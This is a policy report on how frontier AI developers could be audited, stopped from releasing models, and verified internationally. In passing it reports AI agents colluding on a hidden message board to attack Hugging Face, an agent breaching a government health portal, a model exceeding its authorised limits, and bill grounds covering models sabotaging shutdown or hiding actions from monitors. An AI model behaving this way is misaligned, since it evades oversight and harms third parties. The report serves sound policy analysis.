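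By contrast, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have government examiners inspect every covered developer from the outset. The plan covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One group of officials would test the models. Another would examine the company's safety practices, in an arrangement modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Each group can catch problems the other misses. Testers may find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners may find that the company never ran its tests.

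The plan separates checking whether a developer follows its own framework from judging whether that framework is good enough, a distinction the word "audit" often blurs. ARI would eventually let private firms help check compliance, since they would be comparing conduct with a published text. It would never delegate judging the framework itself, because that means deciding how much danger the public should accept.

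Private firms would enter in stages, one area of risk at a time, and only after an official had certified that enough competent firms existed. At first, the government would do every examination. In the middle stage, the government and a private firm chosen by the developer would each examine the company. In the last stage, two private firms would do so, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Even then, officials would do some of the examinations in every area to keep the skill needed to notice a bad one. If two examiners reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate why.

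Only the government could impose binding consequences. Brundage and colleagues also want public rules and public enforcement, so the two positions are closer than they may seem. The disagreement is about who examines companies first, and whether the government needs its own permanent inspectorate or can just supervise private auditors.

Who should build and run the inspections depends largely on what governments lack. Brundage and colleagues stress technical skill and speed. ARI thinks the government can and must keep the expertise, and expects the number of examinations to be the eventual constraint. That number looks manageable for now. The plan lists five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. With five developers, that makes 25 examinations in each cycle, or 50 in the middle stage, of which officials would do half.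 OpenAI's blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors, but Khan writes that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent".

A government inspectorate could be faster to set up because it needs only money, legal powers and staff, while an industry of auditors needs an accreditation scheme, a supervisor and enough firms to compete before it can produce a reliable audit. Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire the staff. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff, with £66 million a year, compared with 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. So one of the largest teams of outside specialists already works for a government. The American equivalent, CAISI, had far fewer resources.

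A public inspectorate would not necessarily be more independent. Officials don't need a developer's business, but they answer to politicians, as the removal of CAISI's director showed. An administration could send harsh examiners to a company it disliked and friendly ones to a company whose investment it was counting on. Government examiners can also rely too heavily on the firms they oversee. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

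For a handful of developers, ARI's sequence seems better. A public inspectorate could start with the five companies and hire private specialists for particular tasks. The government would then learn what a competent audit looks like before it had to accredit others to do one. Private auditors would still be valuable as a second opinion, especially when they disagreed with the public inspectors. The case for relying on them would be stronger if the number of developers grew to twenty or thirty, or if Congress refused to pay for good inspectors.

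Another question is how much liability private auditors should bear. An auditor with 30 employees can't pay for a disaster caused by a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and may also fear that a developer will sue over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore refuse the most dangerous systems, and suggest narrow legal protection for those who follow good practice. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners check the same things, then reduce it once the public depends on the private audit. Auditors have less reason to be careful if they aren't liable for their mistakes, so the protection should shrink as ARI proposes. But if it shrinks too far, only firms with nothing to lose may be willing to take the job.

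### Who should pay?

An auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer can still hire a different auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing degenerated into rubber-stamping in this way before the 2008 crisis. They cite the failures at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

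A common safeguard is to limit how much an auditor may earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. This limit is hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each, and it would need at least seven to meet the 15% limit or ten to meet the 10% limit. An auditor that charged a developer $1 million could also meet the 15% limit by earning about $5.7 million from other work. A large accounting firm could do that easily, but the small specialist groups that know most about frontier models could not. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, and ARI would adjust it to the size of the market. Either way, the rule will offer less protection than it does in fields with more clients.

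Alternatively, the regulator could pay the private firms. ARI proposes that it do so from a fund of fees collected from developers. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar fund, a levy on the whole industry, and payments from large customers or insurers. They insist that somebody other than the audited company must pay at level 3, but they don't pick a model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

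A fund costs very little compared with the sums at stake. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing five developers would cost $25 million. But a fund solves only part of the problem. In the middle stage of ARI's plan, the developer still chooses the private firm, so the firm may lose the client if its report is harsh, even though the regulator pays it. The government also examines the developer at that stage, which would expose a firm that was too lenient. A regime without that second examination should let the regulator choose the auditor as well as pay it.

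Insurers are good candidates to pay for audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they can lose only the amount they have agreed to cover. An insurer that covers the first billion dollars of damage has a strong financial reason to care whether a disaster happens, but not whether it costs two billion or two hundred billion. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI harms altogether. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of everyday failures than of catastrophic ones.

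| | White House Accord | Brundage and colleagues | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | An outside auditor or evaluator | Accredited private auditors | Government examiners; later, private firms as well |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | Not settled; standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a lenient one | The developer, with the government assigning a second firm in the last stage |
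| Who pays | The company, in practice | Not settled; somebody else at level 3 | Developers, through a fund run by the regulator |
| Who sees the findings | A committee of the board | Board and executives; regulators in some cases; a summary for the public | The regulator |
| What follows from failure | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem | Whatever the law provides; bad auditors lose their accreditation | Penalties and orders, which only the government can issue |

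### What changed after Enron

Both plans borrow from the US reform of financial auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Private firms still do the audits, but the board sets auditing standards and examines the quality of their work. Its rules also require auditors to be independent of their clients, and the profession now generally restricts the other services, such as consulting, that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

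Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay higher salaries than the government, but the government would have the final say on its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To make capture harder, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint and remove them. ARI would instead give this job to the government regulator. It rules out any governing body made up of auditing firms because it fears that such a body would become a self-regulating guild.

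Inspecting the auditors carries over well from finance to AI. An inspector can take an old audit, give a second team the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Smaller rules carry over too, such as requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this requirement improved financial audits, and it would be no harder to apply to AI audits.

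The comparison with financial auditing is limited because AI auditors have few rules to apply. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, and they have settled ideas about how large an error must be before it matters. AI auditors have not agreed on how much a model must change before an earlier conclusion no longer holds. An oversight board could punish an AI auditor for skipping a required test, but would find it much harder to punish one for wrongly judging that a new ability was harmless.

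Sarbanes–Oxley's record is also mixed. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest and from a focus on procedure that can miss bigger problems. They also describe rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis, when the reform was already in place. Oversight of auditors therefore seems worth having, but who chooses and pays them still needs to change.

### Examiners who work inside the company

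Periodic audits can also fall behind, because developers can change their models faster than auditors can write reports. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff, could keep up. She could work for a nonprofit, an accounting firm or, like the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors, a government.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The October article lists funding, the level of access and the lines of reporting as unanswered questions. The pledge's value depends on the answers, because an evaluator who can see everything but may report only to the managers who invited her is in effect a consultant.

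The Hugging Face attack shows what embedded evaluators might add. METR and another outside group, Redwood, published reports on it in August, about six weeks after it happened. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Such an investigation helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but an evaluator with continuing access might have found the message board while the agents were still using it, if she had the right to inspect internal tests as well as products awaiting release.

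Governments may also want information that private auditors hold. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission plans to demand information from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic about a series of incidents. If it does, an auditor's findings may reach the government even when nobody has to publish them. That would help enforcement, but companies might tell their auditors less if they expected an agency to read the notes. A law specifying in advance which findings go to the regulator would be fairer to everyone than a subpoena after an incident.

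Embedded evaluators depend heavily on the company's staff, who know where the problems are. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an engineer who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

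A contract between the developer and the evaluator can reduce this problem by listing what staff may discuss without being punished, but the company can end the contract. ARI would protect whistleblowers by statute and let their reports trigger a special examination. At the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to people who disclose hidden computing or theft. These protections are especially important for an evaluator based inside the company, because she works among people whose careers depend on it and may come to see its problems as they do. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict their movement into jobs at the companies they examined. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period, but acknowledge that a long one could be too restrictive when so few people have the skills. As a compromise, they would let recent employees of a developer do narrow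 technical work on an audit but not lead it.

Embedded evaluators would be most useful if the public inspectorate employed or appointed them. The developer would have to give them office space and answer their questions, but it could not choose them, dismiss them or decide who read their reports.

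## Who should be able to stop a release?

When an inspector finds a serious problem, somebody needs the power to act on it. American developers currently decide when to release their models. A law could require deployment approval, so that no model goes on sale until an authority consents. A weaker law could let developers release models freely but give an authority the power to block or recall dangerous ones. The difference matters most when the authority does nothing, perhaps because it is understaffed or hasn't noticed the danger, since only an approval requirement would then keep the model off the market.

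OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law in June 2026. Neither proposed full approval.

### The two company proposals

OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff, computers or other resources, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

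The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide when it does. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. It also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released an unreviewed model after the deadline might therefore lose its government customers, which is the closest the proposal comes to a penalty for skipping the test.

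Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could receive a CAISI report that its model might help cause a disaster, publish the report and release the model the same day. Only bad publicity, lost customers and the threat of lawsuits would restrain the company. Yet OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a different arrangement. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also hire at least one independent evaluator. A government agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer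 or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic offers these powers as options that legislators can combine with various limits. Dario Amodei was firmer in the essay Anthropic released alongside the framework, writing that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it does not meet high safety standards. But the framework doesn't describe a test that every model must pass before release. The developer publishes a system card when it deploys a model and a broader risk report every six months, and the evaluator reviews the latest risk report. So a model released a month after one report could be on sale for five months before the next. OpenAI, by contrast, would guarantee a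 government test before release, but without any power to act on the result.

One of Anthropic's suggested limits would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect developers from a hostile official but give the evaluator much of the power. Suppose the developer and its evaluator both considered a model safe, but the agency had secret intelligence that terrorists were already misusing it. The agency could not use these powers to intervene unless it found a fault in the paperwork or the evaluation. The developer would also normally hire the evaluator, although Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random when the stakes are high.

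Both proposals suit the companies that wrote them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's framework exempts small companies, which weakens that accusation, but a challenger that grew past the thresholds would face costs that Anthropic can already afford. OpenAI's proposal lets developers, including OpenAI, make the final decision.

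### What happens when the deadline passes?

OpenAI's deadline could determine how many models are reviewed. In a hypothetical example, five developers make a total of 30 reviewable releases a year, and each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks. A team working all year can finish between eight and nine evaluations. The table compares a rule that lets the developer release the model when the deadline passes with one that blocks release until the review is finished.

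| Invented example: 30 releases a year | Reviews finished in a year | Models released unreviewed, if the deadline frees them | Wait for a review to start at the end of the year, if models are held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | About 17 | About 13 | 38 weeks |
| Three teams | 26 | 4 | 8 weeks |
| Four teams | All 30 | None, if releases are evenly spaced | None, if releases are evenly spaced |

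If all five developers submitted a model in the same week, even four teams could not review every model within an eight-week deadline. The fifth model would wait six weeks for a team and get its result in week twelve, so it would be released unreviewed. A 30-day deadline, the longest period of government access under Trump's June order, would be too short for any of these evaluations unless several teams could divide the work.

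A rule that makes models wait for CAISI also gives developers a strong reason to ask Congress for more evaluators. They lose little from a shortage of money at the agency if their models can go out anyway. Something similar happened with American medicines, which companies can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them. In 1992 the drug industry accepted fees that paid for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The arrangement has worked well enough for Congress to keep renewing it, though critics worry about a regulator that depends on the industry's money.

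Limiting the duty to fewer releases would help more than extending the deadline. If the law covered only two major releases per developer each year, the ten evaluations would take 60 weeks of work, which two teams could finish with time to spare. The law should also count time towards the deadline only after the developer has handed over everything the evaluators need. Otherwise a company could benefit from its own delay, since OpenAI's list of acceptable reasons for a missed deadline ends with "other constraints".

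### Existing powers in Europe and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model in the EU, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the law's test for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through outside experts. If it has serious, well-founded concerns, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

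The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. The cap could still be too low. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay at most $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion the invented developer in the earlier example earned from its release. The developer could also leave the model off the European market and sell it everywhere else.

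China comes closer to requiring approval before deployment. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Formally this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration to accept it before launching, and officials also test the models. Under the accompanying technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

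Most of the 31 risks in that standard concern what a model might write, such as content that threatens state power or discriminates against people. Few resemble the dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic list. This partly explains how the Chinese authorities could accept 302 services by the end of 2024. One team would need about 35 years to give each of them a six-week evaluation. The rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face would not need a filing.

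### The American bills

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The secretary could act before release, because the power covers development and internal use as well as deployment.

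The bill also connects this power to inspections. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier, which would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the secretary. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but wouldn't need that official's agreement, so a politician would have the final say over the technical experts.

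The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies, rather than the government, would operate the controls. They would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their own systems and use it when ordered. An order might begin by limiting access or disabling one ability. The grounds would include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from its monitors, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

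Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill is mainly about recalling models and might not cover new ones. It covers a system offered to outsiders only if that system earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If each new model counts as a separate system, none could meet that threshold when released. The bill also applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so it probably would not have qualified.

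Some members of Congress want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. A 2025 bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refuse, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). In September 2026, Hawley proposed making companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability would still let developers decide whether to release a system, even if they could not pay for the damage from a disaster.

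| Arrangement | Who can stop a model | On what grounds | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | Its own judgement, after CAISI's recommendations | The developer can release it |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | The developer can release it |
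| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | The developer can release it |
| China's filing rules | Cyberspace Administration | A failed security assessment, mostly about content | The service normally waits |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Loss of control or serious harm | The system stays in use |

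The November elections improved these bills' chances, but probably not enough for a strong one to become law. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

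Some Republicans would vote for AI legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stronger regulation, thinks kill switches might win the two-thirds majorities that a broader bill could not, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls. He also suggests adding AI measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

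Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January, but in late November it was still in committee. So was the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. If Lieu has to reintroduce his, he will be in a better position, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

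### Is an AI model like an aircraft?

Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The comparison supports giving a government the power to stop a release, but it also shows how a government can fail to use that power.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to examine designs and confirm on its behalf that the designs meet FAA rules. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for its aircraft, while the FAA supervised the arrangement and decided which questions to handle itself.

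The 737 MAX was Boeing's update of a 1960s aircraft. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act on a reading from a single sensor. FAA officials who knew about the weaker version did not fully understand these changes. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee later found that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about that test and had not reported it.

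Boeing also had a financial reason to make the MAX look like a small change. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch from the older 737. If only sufficiently large changes required another evaluation, as OpenAI proposes, AI developers would have a similar reason to describe a new model as a minor version.

An MCAS failure contributed to the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX off Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The two crashes killed 346 people. Because the FAA had delegated certification work to Boeing, it lacked important information before it certified the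 aircraft, but after the first crash it had a clear warning and the legal power to act.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and assign these employees government advisers. The law bars managers from interfering with their work and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA also can't delegate certain decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The reform has helped only partly. In 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing employees acting for the FAA could still face retaliation.

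Aircraft are easier to certify than AI models in some respects. Aviation engineers have decades of accident data and a numerical target of no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Nothing comparable exists for loss of control of an AI system. The MAX took about five years to certify, while a developer can replace its best model several times a year. The 2020 rule on assumptions would still work well for AI. A government could evaluate each new kind of danger itself before letting private evaluators take over, as ARI proposes for inspections.

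### The case against a state veto

Officials can block a safe model by mistake, and even a correct decision can take too long. In the earlier invented example, an agency had to classify more than 60% of models correctly to do better than leaving releases to developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies may assume meeting a government requirement is enough for safety. He also doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack.

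In October 2026 the Cato Institute objected on political grounds that a president can already keep a model off the market without a specific statute, a published reason or a threshold. Cato argued that because people use AI to write, argue and make art, a government that controls models can also influence speech. An official could call a model dangerous when the real complaint was that it was "too woke" or that its developer had not cooperated. Cato's main example was the administration's export controls on a leading developer, imposed "with little to no justification".

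That developer was Anthropic, which had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's directive of 12 June. The ban on foreign nationals covered even the company's own foreign employees. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

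Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The order therefore gave officials some influence over Anthropic's future releases as well.

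Cato's description is partly wrong, because the government did have a reason, and a reported jailbreak of a powerful hacking model is a serious one. But legislators from both parties still had to ask what the legal basis was. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) also reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the controls, so Cato goes too far in claiming that companies cannot turn to the courts. Such lawsuits are difficult, however, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies. Challengers must argue mainly that an official exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

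Blocking the models also stopped some security work for about two weeks. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 at the end of June had been using it to find and fix flaws in important software. An official deciding whether to block a hacking model has to consider how defenders use it as well as how attackers might.

The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and the company agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Such a request may be harder to challenge than an order because the government has made no official decision. Outsiders also struggle to find out what officials asked for. A watchdog group has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto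 regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

### Limits on the power to block

Much of Cato's argument is about power without rules, so a statute could answer a good deal of it. The FRONTIER Act would limit the commerce secretary by defining a catastrophe in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage, which would make it hard to block a model for its political opinions. A final order would need a written finding with supporting facts and reasons, and every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington.

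Under these rules, the secretary in the Anthropic case would have had to explain how the jailbreak created an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, the order would probably have failed this test. If it gave the public the full hacking powers of Mythos, the secretary might have been able to justify the order. Normally, he would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. The time limits would have mattered less, since 18 days is well within 45.

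The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies weaker protections. A company could ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to an appeals court, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. That is reasonable when a model has escaped control and every hour matters, but much less so when the order is based on a disputed forecast about an unreleased model.

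American free-speech law offers a useful model for these limits. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reviewed a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof, allowed only a brief restraint before a court ruled, and insisted that the ruling be prompt. Courts have not settled how far such protections apply to AI models, but in the 1990s an appeals panel agreed with the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein that export controls on encryption software unlawfully restricted his speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls.

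Good procedures can't remove every danger. Judges may defer to officials who cite classified evidence, and even a 45-day suspension could erase a developer's lead over competitors. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration might avoid it by giving another reason, such as foreign policy. It is also unclear whether the emergency-order rules would cover an informal request like the one to OpenAI. Congress could require officials to put any such request in writing and report it to a committee, so that a company's agreement did not hide the government's part in the decision.

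### When developers hold models back themselves

Developers sometimes stop a release without an order or a request. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners so that they could secure important software. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

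A government with carefully limited powers probably could not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on that evidence, because a tendency to exceed instructions is worrying but may not amount to an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can act on weaker evidence because it doesn't have to prove its case to a judge. Any law should therefore leave developers free to be more cautious than the government requires.

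A company that shelves a model is also free to change its mind. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale about seven weeks after the report that OpenAI had shelved its predecessor, GPT-6.1. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but no American law required an outsider to confirm that. Holding back GPT-6.1 was also easier because OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only that month. A company that was losing customers and whose best model was a year old would find the same decision much harder.

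The known cases can't show how reliable this restraint is, because outsiders rarely hear about models that developers worried about but sold anyway. A company that withholds a model from customers may also still use it internally, where it can do harm. A law could require a developer that shelves a model for safety reasons to tell the regulator what it found and whether staff are still using the model. The developer would also have to explain what had changed before selling that model or its successor.

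## Who could inspect AI development across borders?

An American law can stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model, but it has no force over a developer in China. AI can still cause harm across borders. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Only states can bind one another by treaty, but private companies own most of the chips, data centres and models that inspectors would need to see.

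Governments are also reluctant to slow their own developers if they can't tell whether a rival is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that agreements may therefore depend on verification, or checks that all parties follow the agreed rules.

### What inspectors would check

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Daley (2026) uses this agreement as a deliberately demanding test case in *Proving the Negative*, although he considers it a weaker bargain than a cap on what models can do. Under the agreement, both countries could keep building better models, and each would get some warning of what the other was building.

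Inspectors would have to establish that each declaration was true and that nothing was missing. For Baker and colleagues, a declaration is true if the model came from the training run described and its test results are genuine. Nothing is missing if the known data centres have no unexplained activity and there are no hidden ones. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

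Each state would first declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if states let the inspectors in (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

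Next, inspectors would check what the chips had been doing. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted to check that the log was accurate. They would then work out whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden run.

In an example with invented figures, a treaty bans undeclared training runs above 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a banned run takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 75% of them, the remaining 54 million are too few for a banned run. But two such data centres working together would have 108 million unexplained chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for about 84% at each. The limit also becomes less meaningful if a developer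 learns to train an equally good model with half the computing, because the run would then take only 35 million chip-hours and stay below the threshold.

Checking the finished model is also difficult, because a state could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one. Some chips can run code in a sealed environment that hides the data from both sides, which could help confirm that the tested and deployed models are the same. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-funded government. Even with perfectly secure chips, inspectors would need tests that measure danger reliably, which domestic inspections also lack.

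### Which tools are ready?

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Inspectors count chips and watch for removals | Possible now, with access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff reveal hidden work | Possible now; depends on how many know and whether they stay loyal |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepts and hacking | In use already; hard for third parties to check |
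| Location reports from chips | The delay in a chip's reply to distant servers shows roughly where it is | Needs chips whose secret keys a state can't extract |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether declared jobs add up to the total computing done | Needs research and trusted computers |
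| Security features inside chips | Chips keep protected records of their own work | Basic versions are common; not yet secure against states |

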